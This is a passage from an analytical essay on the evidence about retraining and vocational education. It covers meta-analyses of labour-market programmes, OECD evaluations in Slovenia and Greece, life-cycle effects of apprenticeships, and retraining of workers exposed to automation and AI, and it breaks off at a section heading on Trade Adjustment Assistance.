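Suppose evaluators find that a retraining course raises employment by 9 percentage points in one country and by 3 in another. Some of the gap may be explained by known differences between the studies, such as one team measuring employment after three years and the other after six months. Some may reflect real differences that the evaluations didn't measure, such as better teachers or closer ties with employers. The rest is due to chance differences between the people sampled.

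Card and colleagues found that the unexplained variation in the estimated effects of labour-market programmes was large compared with sampling error. In a meta-analysis of trials of a single drug, this variation should be small, because every patient takes the same thing. Even a very precise estimate for one Danish course is evidence about only that course, so Card and colleagues gave every estimate equal weight instead of favouring the precise ones.

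For 352 of the estimates, from 83 studies, they could extract the effect on the share of participants in work. The averages, in percentage points, were:

| Programme | Up to 1 year after it ends | 1 to 2 years after | More than 2 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Job-search help | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Hiring subsidies in private firms | 1.1 | 6.2 | 21.1 |
| Public jobs | −3.6 | −1.1 | 0.8 |
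| Mixed and other programmes | 7.2 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| All | 1.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 |

(The working paper omits the minus sign from the first figure for public jobs, but its other averages add up only if that figure is negative.)

Training is slow to raise employment because people search less and find fewer jobs while they are on a course, an effect called lock-in. Suppose a six-month course lowers trainees' employment rate by 10 points while it lasts and raises it by 7 points afterwards. After a year, the average trainee has worked about five days less than a similar person who did not train. Trainees catch up after about 15 months, and after three years they have worked a month and a half more. With a two-month course that has the same later benefit, they catch up in the fifth month. A benchmark based on work in the first year would rank the country with short courses higher, although both courses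 help equally once they are over.

The rise in the averages could be misleading, since the early and late figures come from different studies. Card and colleagues checked this by following the same programme and the same kind of participants over time. The effect of training still grew, by 3.2 points on average between the first period and the second, but the effect of hiring subsidies did not. The 21.1 for subsidies in the table comes from only 16 estimates and may reflect which schemes researchers followed for longest.

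### How much the country matters

Card and colleagues also grouped countries and estimated how effects differed between the groups, holding constant the type of programme, the participants, the time horizon and features of the study. The table shows those differences alongside some others from the same model.

| Comparison | Difference in effect, points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public jobs, against training | −8.0 | ±3.9 |
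| Long-term unemployed, against other registered unemployed | +8.3 | ±6.3 |
| Women only, against mixed groups | +4.7 | ±4.5 |
| More than two years after the programme, against the first year | +4.5 | ±2.9 |
| Germany, Austria and Switzerland, against Nordic countries | +5.6 | ±5.3 |
| Eastern Europe, against Nordic countries | +2.2 | ±6.1 |
| Latin America, against Nordic countries | +0.9 | ±10.4 |
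| English-speaking countries, against Nordic countries | −2.6 | ±5.9 |

Programmes in the German-speaking countries do better, but the difference is only just beyond the margin of error. In a version of the model that lets the effects of each type of programme develop differently over time, the difference falls to 4.5 points and the margin of error includes zero. Card and colleagues found no large or significant differences among the other groups of countries, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the groups are equal. Latin American programmes could be anywhere from 9 points worse than Nordic ones to 11 points better, a wide range given that the average effect in the whole sample is only 4.5 points.

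The order of the country groups also depends on how one scores an effect. Card and colleagues ran a second analysis that classed each estimate only as significantly positive, insignificant or significantly negative. On the same 352 estimates, the English-speaking countries move from last of seven groups to first. Significance depends on precision as well as size, so a small positive effect measured precisely can score higher than a large, uncertain one. Across all 857 estimates, the German-speaking countries' lead is not statistically significant.

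Card and colleagues then replaced the groups with 37 country indicators, which gave each country its own average. Job-search help went from 3.3 to 5.3 points worse than training, and mixed programmes from 1.5 to 4.5 points worse. Most other results changed modestly. The researchers infer that countries which use these two types heavily tend to get relatively good results from every type of programme. So countries probably differ, and a comparison of programme types that ignores this makes job-search help look better than it is.

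But these data cannot support a credible ranking of countries. Germany supplies 253 of the 857 estimates and Denmark 115, while fourteen countries have three or fewer. South Korea and Singapore tie with Germany for first place on labour-market policy in the Automation Readiness Index, but South Korea has only three estimates and Singapore has none. Japan, which ranks fourth, also has none. Only 17 of Denmark's estimates give the number of percentage points a programme adds to employment.

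A rough calculation shows how much of the variation the German-speaking lead could explain. From the averages for positive, insignificant and negative results, one can work out that the 352 estimates have a standard deviation of at least 6.4 points. A gap between two groups explains most when each has half the estimates, and then

share of variance explained = ¼ × 5.6² ÷ 6.4² = 19%

With the smaller lead of 4.5 points, the share is 12%. These are upper limits. Programme type and time horizon together explain between 13% and 21% of the variation on a closely related measure, so neither where a programme runs nor what kind it is explains very much. The full model, including participants and country group, explains about 40%. The other 60% is mostly variation among programmes with similar recorded characteristics. Some of it may come from differences between countries in the same group, such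 as Sweden and Denmark.

### Better programmes, or different studies?

The German-speaking countries' lead could have causes other than better programmes. None of the estimates from those three countries comes from a randomised trial, compared with 39% of the Nordic ones and 31% of the English-speaking ones. If caseworkers in Germany sent more motivated people to training, and researchers could not fully correct for this, the estimated effects for Germany would be too high.

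Card and colleagues partly answer this. Once they account for other differences, trials produce estimates only 0.9 points lower than other methods, which is reassuring about the literature as a whole. But the comparison comes entirely from countries other than Germany, so it can't show how well the correction worked there. And its margin of error is 3.9 points, which is most of the lead that needs explaining.

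Researchers in different regions also measure different things. In the German-speaking countries, 83% of estimates concern whether people are in work. The figure is 31% in the Nordic countries, where many studies measure how quickly people leave unemployment for a job, and 26% in the English-speaking countries, where earnings are a more common measure. Comparing effects in percentage points of employment therefore excludes most of the Nordic and English-speaking evidence, and the remaining estimates may not be typical.

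The evaluations also cover different programmes in different regions. Training accounts for 62% of the German-speaking estimates, 17% of the Nordic ones and 97% of the Latin American ones. If each type of programme had the same effect everywhere, equal to its average one to two years after the programme ends, the Nordic average would still be 4.3 points and the Latin American one 6.6, because researchers evaluated different mixes of programmes. The model corrects for this mix, but a simple average of each country's published results does not.

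Timing may matter even more. Across all countries, Card and colleagues found that effects were about one point larger for each point slower that the economy grew, though the result was only marginally significant. In the four countries with the most estimates (Denmark, France, Germany and the United States), effects were 3.2 points larger for each point. At that rate, growth 1.8 points slower would be enough to produce the whole German-speaking lead.

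However, 147 of the 200 estimates from those four countries are German, and the pattern comes mainly from the large effects of programmes that started in the early 2000s, when Germany was growing slowly. Anything else that was unusual about German programmes in those years would look like an effect of slow growth. Card and colleagues point out that the participants or the programmes may change in a recession.

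Earlier research makes the business cycle a more believable explanation. According to Card and colleagues, Kluve's 2010 review of close to 100 European studies found larger effects in countries where unemployment was higher. That alone would prove little, because countries with high unemployment differ from others in many ways. But separate studies within Germany and within Sweden found the same relationship, which permanent differences between countries cannot explain. Comparing an evaluation from a slump in one country with one from a boom in another is therefore a poor way to decide which country has the better programme.

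### What later collections add

Newer meta-analyses deal with some of these problems. Vooren, Haelermans and colleagues (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Active Labor Market Policies*, used 654 estimates from 57 studies and corrected for each country's economic conditions. They measured every result from the start of the programme, which includes the months of lock-in, whereas Card and colleagues measured theirs from the end. Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues (2025), in *What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?*, included only randomised trials. This removes one difference between countries, but the same rule would have excluded every German, Austrian and Swiss estimate in the older collection.

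In *Labour market effects of training programmes in the EU*, Di Pietro (2025) pooled 379 estimates from 103 studies of programmes between 1980 and 2020. He found that the programmes were moderately effective on average, with larger benefits in the longer term. The slow start seen in the worldwide sample therefore also appears in the EU.

The most useful check is the European Commission's *Meta-analysis of the European Social Fund counterfactual impact evaluations* (2026), which covers employment programmes that the EU pays for in its member states through the fund. It found an average effect on employment of 6.5 points. Hiring subsidies did best, at 14.6 points, and public jobs did worst, at −4.8.

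These evaluations come from a very different mix of countries. In an earlier edition, Haepp and Serrano-Alarcón (2024) counted 26 Italian studies out of 89 and only nine German ones, while Card and colleagues had four estimates from Italy and 253 from Germany. Yet both collections show strong results for subsidies, at least in the long run, and poor ones for public jobs, with training in between. Because the order is the same in two such different samples, it probably carries over from one European country to another.

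The Social Fund data are no better for ranking countries, since eight of the 19 countries in the earlier edition had just one or two studies. Even the overall average depends on how the estimates are weighted. Haepp and Serrano-Alarcón got 7.7 points when they used every published estimate and 6.5 when they gave each programme equal weight, because reports that split their results into more subgroups tended to show larger effects. A country whose evaluators usually report results for men and women separately would have had more influence on the first figure.

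### Similar methods in Slovenia and Greece

Evaluations that use similar methods in several countries should be easier to compare. The OECD has published such studies for Slovenia, Greece, Finland and Lithuania. It is also working with the European Commission on a five-year project, described in the OECD's *Policy impact evaluation through the use of linked administrative and survey data*. Linked data combine the records that different agencies hold on the same person, so researchers can follow a jobseeker from the unemployment register into a course and then a job.

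OECD's *Evaluation of training programmes for unemployed workers in Slovenia* matched each trainee with a jobseeker who did not enter a programme that month but seemed equally likely to, based on past earnings, the caseworker's rating of employability and other records. OECD's *Evaluation of training programmes for unemployed workers in Greece* used the same general approach.

| | Slovenia | Greece |
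|---|---|---|
| Programmes | Five, 2015–18 | Three, in 2017 and 2020 |
| Usual length | Just under 2 months | 5 to 7 months |
| Trainees in work a year after starting | 44.8% | About 18% |
| Matched non-trainees in work | 34.2% | About 11% |
| Effect | 10.6 points | About 7 points |
| Effect relative to non-trainees' employment | 31% | 64% |
| Effect relative to non-trainees out of work | 16% | 8% |
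| Extra days worked over three years | 100 | 66 |

Training raised employment by the most percentage points in Slovenia. Greece had the largest increase relative to what employment would have been without training, because so few Greek jobseekers found work without it. Slovenia again had the largest effect as a share of the people who would otherwise have been out of work. All three comparisons are legitimate, and official documents mix them. For example, the European Commission (2026) gives the Social Fund's average effect as both nearly 6 percentage points and 15%.

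The gap of about 3.6 points between the countries is much smaller than the range among Slovenia's five programmes, whose effects after a year ran from about 5 points to about 17. Institutional Training, the cheapest of the five, had the smallest effect, while a scheme that prepares people for national vocational qualifications had one of the largest. A minister who wanted to copy "Slovenian training" would therefore need to know which programme to copy.

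The gap between Slovenia and Greece also partly reflects differences in timing and data. A year after starting, most Slovenian trainees had been out of their course for ten months, but most Greek trainees for only five to seven. Two of the three Greek programmes began in early 2020, so their graduates looked for work during the pandemic. Greek registers also miss informal jobs, and informal activity may amount to a quarter of the country's GDP. If training moved people from informal jobs into registered ones, the measured effect would count some people who already had work as newly employed, but the OECD notes that missing informal jobs could bias the results in either direction.

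Slovenia and Greece differ most in who gained. In Slovenia, training raised men's employment by 13.5 points and women's by 7, and it helped people who had been unemployed for over a year more than others. In Greece, men's and women's gains did not differ consistently, and people with shorter spells of unemployment gained about 5 points more. Greek men under 30 gained 19 points and men over 50 only 6, while in Slovenia the over-50s did at least as well as the young, although those estimates are imprecise. In Finland, the OECD found the largest gains among women and older people. Card and colleagues found larger average gains for women and the long-term unemployed. Slovenia fits that pattern only for the long-term unemployed, and Greece fits it for neither group.

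Countries can appear to differ in who benefits partly because different groups enter different programmes. In Slovenia, men were more likely than women to be in the two most effective programmes, and some of the programmes were designed for the long-term unemployed.

The OECD compared its results with those of Card and colleagues and found that Slovenian and Greek training mostly ranked in the top quarter. It warns that methods and periods differ between studies. Its matching may also have failed to account for trainees' greater motivation, which would raise the estimates for both countries and make their training look better in comparison with programmes evaluated using more rigorous designs.

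The OECD offers another explanation for Greece's result, and it applies to any ranking by effect. Greece spent very little on training at the time, so the courses may have met a large unmet need, and the effect could shrink as the government expands them. Suppose training raises the employment rate of a country's first 1,000 trainees by 12 percentage points and would raise that of the next 9,000 by 6. Training all 10,000 would cut the average effect to 6.6 points and lower the country's ranking, even though the number of extra people in work would rise from 120 to 660. Finland, one of the biggest spenders in the OECD on training for the unemployed, could look worse than Greece for this reason alone.

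The evaluations do not share a common design either. The Greek and Slovenian teams had different registers, so they matched people on different characteristics. OECD's *Evaluation of Active Labour Market Policies in Finland* (2023) also used a method that compares changes over time between matched groups. An OECD working paper finds significant gaps in other countries' capacity to link data and run such evaluations, so they may take years to produce anything similar.

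### Taking a result across a border

A government without its own evaluation can use Card and colleagues' model to forecast a programme's effect. Training raises employment by 6.6 percentage points on average one to two years after it ends. The model leaves 60% of the variation in effects unexplained, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at least 5 points, so a new course could plausibly have an effect anywhere between −3 and 16 points. That range spans 19 points, compared with about 12 among the five programmes in Slovenia. Sampling error in the original studies accounts for some of the unexplained variation, but Card and colleagues judge it to be the smaller part.

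The forecast also relies on old programmes, since most of the estimates date from the 1990s and early 2000s. Weber (2021) observes in *What works?* that newer programmes are more specialised and more often involve employers or train people for occupations with shortages.

Evidence from the same country seems to be a better guide. An earlier study of Slovenia's Institutional Training covered 2009 to 2012 and found effects of about 3 points after one year and 5 after two. For 2015 to 2018, the OECD found similar effects of 4.6 and 5.5 points, even though the labour market had changed. Estimates of the gain in earnings differed more, at about €800 over three years in the earlier study and €2,300 in the later one.

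When a programme has an unusually large effect in one country, other countries that copy it will not get all of the extra effect. Slovenia's qualification scheme added about 17 points, some 10 more than training usually does. It helps people to certify skills they largely have already, so its value depends on how much employers look for the certificate. Slovenian training also sent people into occupations that were short of staff. A year after starting training, almost 10% of trainees were working as security guards, compared with under 1% of similar people who had not trained, and many other trainees were driving buses and lorries. A country that already has plenty of guards and drivers could get much less from the same courses.

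## Vocational training and the dual system

Evaluations of adult training usually follow people for a few years, but a teenager's vocational education has to last almost fifty, and machines and software may change an occupation several times in that time. The Automation Readiness Index awards points for a national dual system, which implies that apprenticeships prepare people well for automation. Some economists suspect the opposite. An apprentice learns one occupation thoroughly and is useful to an employer straight away, but if technology removes that occupation, someone with a broader education may find it easier to learn another.

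According to the OECD, young people with vocational qualifications have higher employment rates, on average, than those with general ones. Most researchers accept this early benefit but disagree about how these workers fare at age 50.

### An early lead that fades

*General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) uses the International Adult Literacy Survey, which tested adults' basic skills and recorded their schooling and work in 18 countries between 1994 and 1998. The paper focuses on 10,615 men aged 16 to 65 in eleven countries with large vocational sectors: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Slovenia and Switzerland. It leaves out women because their participation in paid work had changed too much between generations.

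They compared men only with others in the same country, so national differences such as Swiss prosperity drop out. The employment gap is the rate for men with a general education minus the rate for men with a vocational one, and the model lets it change steadily with age:

gap at a given age = gap at 16 + change per year × (age − 16)

In the simplest version, men with a general education are 6.9 percentage points less likely to be in work at 16 than men with a vocational education. The gap closes by 2.1 points every ten years, so it reaches zero after about 33 years, at age 49. After that, men with a general education are more likely to have a job.

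The pattern is strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where apprenticeships are most common. The table shows the gap in percentage points for the youngest and oldest workers.

| | Men aged 21–30 | Men aged 56–65 |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven countries | −4.7 | +6.1 |
| Denmark, Germany and Switzerland | −6.7 | +19.8 |

In Chile, Italy, New Zealand and the United States, which have small vocational sectors by the study's criteria, the gap did not clearly change with age. But a large vocational sector did not guarantee the pattern. Analyzed individually, only five of the eleven countries show it with any statistical confidence, and the Netherlands and Hungary show no sign of it.

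Hanushek and colleagues repeated the analysis with data on 118,604 men from a 2006 German household survey. They compared men within the same group of occupations and excluded jobs that involve heavy lifting or long hours of standing, in case physical wear explained the result. The employment rates of men with vocational and general education still crossed at age 43. Their incomes crossed at around 30, so vocational workers may fall behind in pay long before they fall behind in employment.

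With later earnings discounted at 3% a year, Germans with a general education had lifetime earnings 24% higher than those with a vocational education, and the gap in Denmark was 6%. In Switzerland, men with a vocational education earned 8% more than those with a general education. Hanushek and colleagues suggest that broad skills pay off more where the economy changes faster, since Swiss income per head grew only half as fast as Danish or German income between 1970 and 2000. That is plausible, but many other explanations would fit the results from three countries equally well.

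### Age, generation and retirement

A single survey cannot follow anyone through a career. It compares a man of 60, who left school in the 1950s, with a man of 20 who left in the 1990s:

difference between old and young = effect of ageing + difference between generations

If general schools in the 1950s took only the ablest pupils, those pupils would do well at 60 whatever they had studied. To test this, Hanushek and colleagues controlled for literacy scores, which raised the age at which people with a general education become more likely to be employed than those with a vocational one from 49 to 54. Controlling for mothers' education and the share of each generation in each track made little further difference to how fast the employment gap changed with age. These checks make a generational explanation less likely but can't exclude it, because literacy and parents' schooling capture only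 part of what makes someone employable.

People also choose their track. If abler or more ambitious people always prefer general education, their choice shifts the employment gap between the tracks equally at every age. This distorts the starting gap but not the rate at which the gap changes, and the age at which the vocational advantage disappears depends on both. If the men who chose general education would have been 3 percentage points more likely to be in work anyway, the true effect of general education at 16 would be −9.9 points instead of −6.9, and it would not turn positive until age 63. The fading of the vocational advantage is therefore better established than the age at which it disappears, and the lifetime earnings figures are as uncertain as the starting gap.

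Early retirement is another possible explanation, because the figures count retired men as not employed. Excluding men outside the labour force reduces the change in the gap across the eleven countries from 2.2 points per decade in the full model to 1.0, which is no longer statistically significant. In the three apprenticeship countries, the change falls from 5.1 points to 2.4 but remains significant. Hanushek and colleagues regard these lower figures as underestimates, because older Germans who lost their jobs often moved from unemployment into early retirement.

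To rule out a preference for retiring early as the explanation, they studied Austrian men whose workplaces closed in the 1980s. They compared each man's employment over the next ten years with that of similar men whose workplaces stayed open. Manual workers recovered better than white-collar workers among men under 50, but did 6.7 points worse among those aged 50 to 55.

Two problems weaken the Austrian evidence. The records do not include education, so manual work is used as a proxy for vocational training, yet fewer than half of white-collar workers had a general education, even on a generous definition. The reversal also depends on how one measures the loss. The 6.7 points are relative to the number of similar men still in work, which falls steeply at that age. In plain percentage points of employment, the over-50s in both groups lost about the same.

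### One newer survey, two conclusions

Two teams re-examined the question using PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, from 2011–12. In *Vocational vs. General Education and Employment over the Life-Cycle*, Hampf and Woessmann (2016) studied men in 16 countries and found the same reversal in the ten with large vocational sectors. It was strongest in Austria, Denmark and Germany. Early retirement had become much rarer by then. In Germany, the share of retirees who had stopped working before 61 fell from 56% in 1995 to 25% in 2012. Generous pensions are therefore unlikely to fully explain the reversal.

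Forster, Bol and van de Werfhorst (2016), in *Vocational Education and Employment over the Life Cycle*, studied men and women in 22 countries. They also found that the early employment advantage of vocational education later becomes a disadvantage, but they did not find that dual systems make the decline steeper.

| Study | Data | Age at which general education overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hanushek and colleagues | 11 countries, 1994–98, men | 49, or 54 allowing for literacy |
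| Hanushek and colleagues | Germany, 2006, men | 43 |
| Hampf and Woessmann | 10 countries, 2011–12, men | 48 |
| Hampf and Woessmann | Austria, Denmark and Germany, 2011–12, men | 44 |
| Forster and colleagues | 22 countries, 2011–12, men | 45 |
| Forster and colleagues | 22 countries, 2011–12, women | 36 |

Hampf and Woessmann attribute the disagreement to Forster and colleagues' index of vocational systems and to countries where the survey does not clearly identify the type of education. Their criticism of the index is weaker for dual systems, which Forster and colleagues measured by a simple percentage of pupils.

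The two teams' estimates appear to be closer than their conclusions. In Forster and colleagues' model, a vocationally educated man's odds of being in work, relative to a man with a general education, fall by about 1.7% a year on average. Their estimates imply that the odds fall about 1.1 percentage points a year faster with a dual system as large as Denmark's than with none. The margin of error is 1.3 points, so the true difference could be zero, but the decline could also be much steeper with a dual system.

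Vocational workers in dual systems start from a higher point, so a steeper decline need not leave them worse off when they are older. On the same estimates, a vocational worker's relative odds at 16 are almost twice as high with a Danish-sized dual system as without one. Despite the faster decline, they would still be about 15% higher at 65. Forster and colleagues therefore think older vocational workers may, if anything, fare better under strong dual systems. But the same imprecision weakens both this claim and the case against dual systems, so neither team has settled whether apprenticeships harm older workers.

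Studies that follow the same people for years should better separate the effects of age from those of generation. *Variation in employment inequality between workers with vocational and general education* (2026) uses more than a million yearly observations from Australia, Germany, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In these data, the late-career disadvantage of vocational education appears mainly among people with tertiary qualifications. At secondary level, where most apprenticeships belong, vocational graduates often have equal or better employment prospects throughout their careers.

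In *Understanding Differences in Career Inequality Between Workers with Vocational and General Education*, Decker (2024) used panels from the same five countries and found a pronounced reversal only in Germany, and there only among people with tertiary education. If dual systems caused the reversal, Switzerland should have shown it too. Hanushek and colleagues, using the 2012 edition of the German household survey, instead found a faster change at secondary level than at tertiary level. The conflict may come partly from how researchers classify qualifications, since Hanushek and colleagues counted German polytechnic degrees as vocational.

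### Pupils just above and just below the line

Admission rules let researchers compare similar people. In Finland, oversubscribed programmes admit pupils mainly on their school grades, so some narrowly get into a track and others narrowly miss it. In *Labor market returns to vocational secondary education*, Silliman and Virtanen (2021) studied pupils who left compulsory school between 1996 and 2000 and had applied to both tracks.

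Across all Finnish applicants, those admitted to vocational education earned about €27,500 a year at age 33, compared with €31,500 for those admitted to general education. But the vocational group had started with much lower grades. Among similar pupils close to an admission cut-off, enrolling in vocational education raised income at 33 by 6%, the opposite of what the simple comparison suggests, and had no effect on months in work.

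This does not directly contradict the cross-country finding on employment, because 33 is well below the ages at which those lines cross. It fits less well with the finding on pay, since German incomes crossed at about 30. Silliman and Virtanen calculated lifetime income under several scenarios and think the gain is highly unlikely to become a loss before retirement. However, their data don't cover most of a working life, so the calculation depends on assumptions about pay after the mid-thirties.

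The two approaches also describe different people, since cross-country comparisons cover the average vocational and general graduate, while the Finnish estimate applies to pupils with middling grades who would consider either track. Silliman and Virtanen suggest that vocational education may help pupils with low grades even more and may harm those with high grades who apply only to general schools. The averages could then favour general education even if many pupils are right to choose a vocational course.

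Finnish vocational education is also mostly classroom teaching, with work placements of one or two months. It includes languages and mathematics, and graduates can go on to higher education. The result shows that vocational schooling can pay, but it is not a test of the dual system.

Past reforms show what happens when a government changes the courses themselves. EENEE (2021), a European network of education economists, published a brief suggesting fewer, broader apprenticeships with more general content, so that graduates stay employable for longer. Evidence from earlier reforms gives this limited support. In their review of research, Silliman and Virtanen report that studies in Sweden and the Netherlands found no labour-market benefit from adding general content to vocational courses, and that in Sweden more pupils dropped out. But the Swedish pilot ran from 1988 to 1993, and its pupils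 were in their forties at most when the study appeared in 2016, so the study could not have measured any benefit late in their careers.

Bertrand, Mogstad and Mountjoy studied a similar reform in Norway. According to Silliman and Virtanen's summary, more pupils chose the vocational track after the reform, and those it drew in earned more. A reform like this changes both what a course teaches and who takes it, so comparing vocational graduates before and after would be misleading. The Finnish cut-offs avoid this problem because the courses are the same on both sides.

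### Learning after the apprenticeship

If vocational skills do become outdated faster, later learning could make up for the loss, but vocational workers seem to get less of this learning. In the apprenticeship countries, Hanushek and colleagues found that as men grew older, those with a general education became increasingly likely to receive job-related training relative to those with a vocational education. In *Vocational education, general education, and on-the-job learning over the life cycle*, Tobback, Verhaest and colleagues (2023) found that vocational graduates learn less on the job than general graduates for most of their careers, a gap that comes mainly from the dual-system countries in the data. Part of the problem may therefore lie in the training that employers and governments offer in mid-career, rather than in the apprenticeship itself.

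Silliman and Virtanen also matched the occupations of people in the Finnish study to measures of how routine the tasks are and how easily firms could move them abroad. Pupils who just got into vocational education were no more likely to end up in vulnerable jobs than those who just missed it. This counts against the claim that vocational education leads to work that machines will soon take over. But how routine a job is mainly indicates its exposure to older kinds of automation, and the Finnish records end in 2017, before generative AI.

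American payroll data provide some evidence that AI may do less harm to jobs that rely on practical experience. If so, it could favour apprentices, who gain that experience early. But it could also hurt them, because dual systems train bank clerks, whose work is more exposed to AI, as well as roofers. A useful test would compare the pay and employment over time of young people from the vocational and academic tracks in equally exposed occupations in Germany or Switzerland.

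### Copying the dual system

A government can write an apprenticeship law in a year, but the system works only if employers offer places. Employers' financial returns from training differ even between countries with established systems. According to research that Hanushek and colleagues cite, 60% of training firms in Switzerland made a net gain from apprentices during the training, partly because apprentices' wages were relatively low, while 93% of training firms in Germany made a net loss.

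German firms may recover some of that loss by keeping the people they train. About half of German apprentices stayed with their firm for at least a year afterwards, compared with 36% in Switzerland. To break even,

gain needed from each apprentice who stays = net cost per apprentice ÷ share who stay

If training costs a firm €10,000 per apprentice and half of them stay, each one who stays must be worth €20,000 more to the firm than someone hired from outside. If only a fifth stay, the figure is €50,000. A country where young workers change jobs often would therefore struggle to copy the German model without subsidies. The Swiss model depends less on apprentices staying, but it requires them to do enough productive work for their pay.

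Other institutions matter as well. Forster and colleagues point out that countries with strong dual systems also tend to have employment protection and generous pensions, and that vocational tracks attract pupils only if the jobs they lead to are reasonably secure. Even so, they see no evidence that a stronger vocational sector in the United States would harm workers later in life.

American programmes have tried parts of the dual system. Silliman and Virtanen cite a randomised trial in disadvantaged communities in which more vocational content in secondary school raised earnings after graduation. In Massachusetts, Connecticut and North Carolina, researchers used the element of chance in admissions to oversubscribed schools to study the effects of vocational education. They found that it can help more pupils graduate on time, with mixed effects on entry to higher education. These results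 support teaching occupational skills in school, but they do not show that American employers would take on and pay apprentices on the scale that German employers do.

A government that did copy the whole system could see youth employment improve within a few years, but a loss of employment in later life would take about three decades to appear. The harm might show up earlier in pay, since German workers with vocational training fell behind those with general education in income more than ten years before they did in employment. If places in popular apprenticeships were assigned by lottery, officials could compare the winners' earnings with the losers' from the start.

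## Retraining for workers displaced by automation

Better vocational schools come too late for workers who have already lost their jobs to automation, such as a 50-year-old claims clerk. It is hard to study how retraining affects these workers, because unemployment registers usually show a person's last occupation but not whether software or a fall in sales ended the job. Researchers therefore study the closest groups they can identify. In Austria, they have studied unemployed people whose old jobs consisted largely of routine tasks. In the United States, they have studied trainees from occupations that AI could affect, and factory workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition.

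### Austria: faster job-finding, once the course is over

Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer (2019), in *Automation, Offshoring, and the Role of Public Policies*, followed 30,000 men and 30,000 women who were unemployed at some time between 2000 and 2013. They scored each person's last occupation by how routine it was, since computers can most easily take over tasks that follow fixed rules:

automation risk = logarithm of [routine tasks ÷ (manual tasks × abstract tasks)]

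A customer service clerk scores about one standard deviation higher on automation risk than a construction worker. In 2000, a difference of that size lowered men's rate of finding a job by about 8% and women's by about 15%. By 2013, the figure for men had doubled to 16%, while the figure for women was unchanged. The median man who found a job took 81 days. At that pace, the extra risk adds about a week to the search in 2000 (81 ÷ 0.92 = 88 days) and about two weeks in 2013 (81 ÷ 0.84 = 96 days).

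Training made up for much of this disadvantage. Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer used each course's start date to separate the effect of training from differences between people. Poor prospects reduce someone's chance of finding a job throughout a spell of unemployment, but a course can change that chance only once it has started. If people cannot predict the exact start date, a change in job-finding from that date on is probably due to the course. The average man in the data was unemployed about six times, so the researchers could also account for lasting differences in ability. The method would overstate the benefit if caseworkers told people about their places weeks ahead and those people stopped looking for work while they waited.

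A more serious limitation is that these results leave out lock-in. The average course lasted about three months, and Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer stopped the clock while people were on it. If nobody takes a job during a course, it shortens the total time out of work only when

rise in the job-finding rate > course length ÷ (expected search without the course − course length)

If someone would otherwise need 200 days to find a job, a 90-day course has to raise their job-finding rate afterwards by 82% (90 ÷ 110) to avoid lengthening their time out of work. For someone who would need 600 days, 18% is enough (90 ÷ 510). Three months of training is much longer than a two-week delay in finding work, so it makes sense mainly for people who would otherwise be out of work for a long time or who will get a better job because of it.

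Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer found little sign that training led to better jobs. It generally lowered the wage in the next job, though the effects varied, and they conclude that caseworkers care more about how quickly people find work than about the quality of the job. Younger workers and highly qualified men gained most from training, and people with little education gained least. Workers from automatable jobs gained more than others, but mostly because caseworkers sent them on courses sooner. In the published version of the study, *Automation, Unemployment, and the Role of Labor Market Training* (2021), they add that training had become less effective over the years. The Austrian data don't include people's new occupations, so they can't show whether trainees left automatable work or returned to it.

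### AI-exposed trainees in the United States

American records do include the occupation that at least some trainees entered after training. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied people who trained under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on help for jobseekers, or its predecessor. They rated occupations by how suitable their tasks were for machine learning and called the top half highly exposed. Many of the most exposed trainees had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks. These trainees had not necessarily lost a job to AI, and only 35% of all trainees were in the programme for displaced workers. Most of the rest were in one for disadvantaged adults.

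Hyman and colleagues matched 108,215 periods of training with similar jobseekers who had received only job-search help. In the three quarters after they left the programme, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, or about 14%. This gain was about 25% smaller than that of trainees from other occupations. People who trained for a highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040, less than those who trained for other work.

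These are large returns for so soon after a course, but it could take years for them to repay the time spent. Trainees stayed in the programme one to two quarters longer than their matches, and had earned about $11,000 a quarter before it. If the matches spent that extra time in work at similar pay, then for one lost quarter

time to break even = $11,000 ÷ $1,470 = 7.5 quarters

For two lost quarters it would be 15, or almost four years. The data cover only three quarters after training.

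The estimates also come from a small part of the programme. Only 22% of the training records include occupations, and the main analysis requires earnings in all three quarters before and after the programme, which excludes trainees who found no work. Hyman and colleagues got almost the same returns when they dropped the earnings requirement. Selection bias is harder to rule out. Trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand, which is reassuring, but caseworkers decide who gets a place. Hyman and colleagues think this makes who trains partly a matter of chance, but caseworkers could equally favour the keenest applicants, which would make selection less random.

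In a revised paper with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that highly exposed American workers gained about $1,000 a quarter from retraining before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and partly to more courses in skills that complement AI. In the earlier version, they also cite the labour shortages of those years, since employers who are short of applicants may take more notice of a certificate. Card and colleagues, by contrast, found larger effects when growth was slow. If the American result is the better guide, retraining will help least when AI puts many people out of work at once.

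*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* by Jacobs and Canedy (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the same programme. Only about 5% of the roughly 23 million completed periods of participation, mostly between 2017 and 2023, included any training. Among participants with adequate data, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

Among participants who trained, about 76% had higher real earnings afterwards, 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29% moved to jobs with less routine manual work. About 22% of those who did not train moved to less routine work. Jacobs and Canedy call the difference slight, although 39% is nearly double 22%. They rightly decline to treat it as an effect of training, because people choose whether to train. Much of the rise in pay was probably a recovery that would have happened anyway, since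 people tend to sign up after an unusually bad spell, and trainees had been earning only about half as much as other participants. The figures also leave out people who left the programme without finding work.

The two American studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Jacobs and Canedy mostly describe people who never trained, while Hyman and colleagues estimate the effect of training on those who received it. The studies also measure different risks. The most common job after training was lorry driving, at 16%. A cashier who becomes a lorry driver is less exposed to language models, but self-driving vehicles may eventually take over the new job.

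### Two verdicts on Trade Adjustment Assistance

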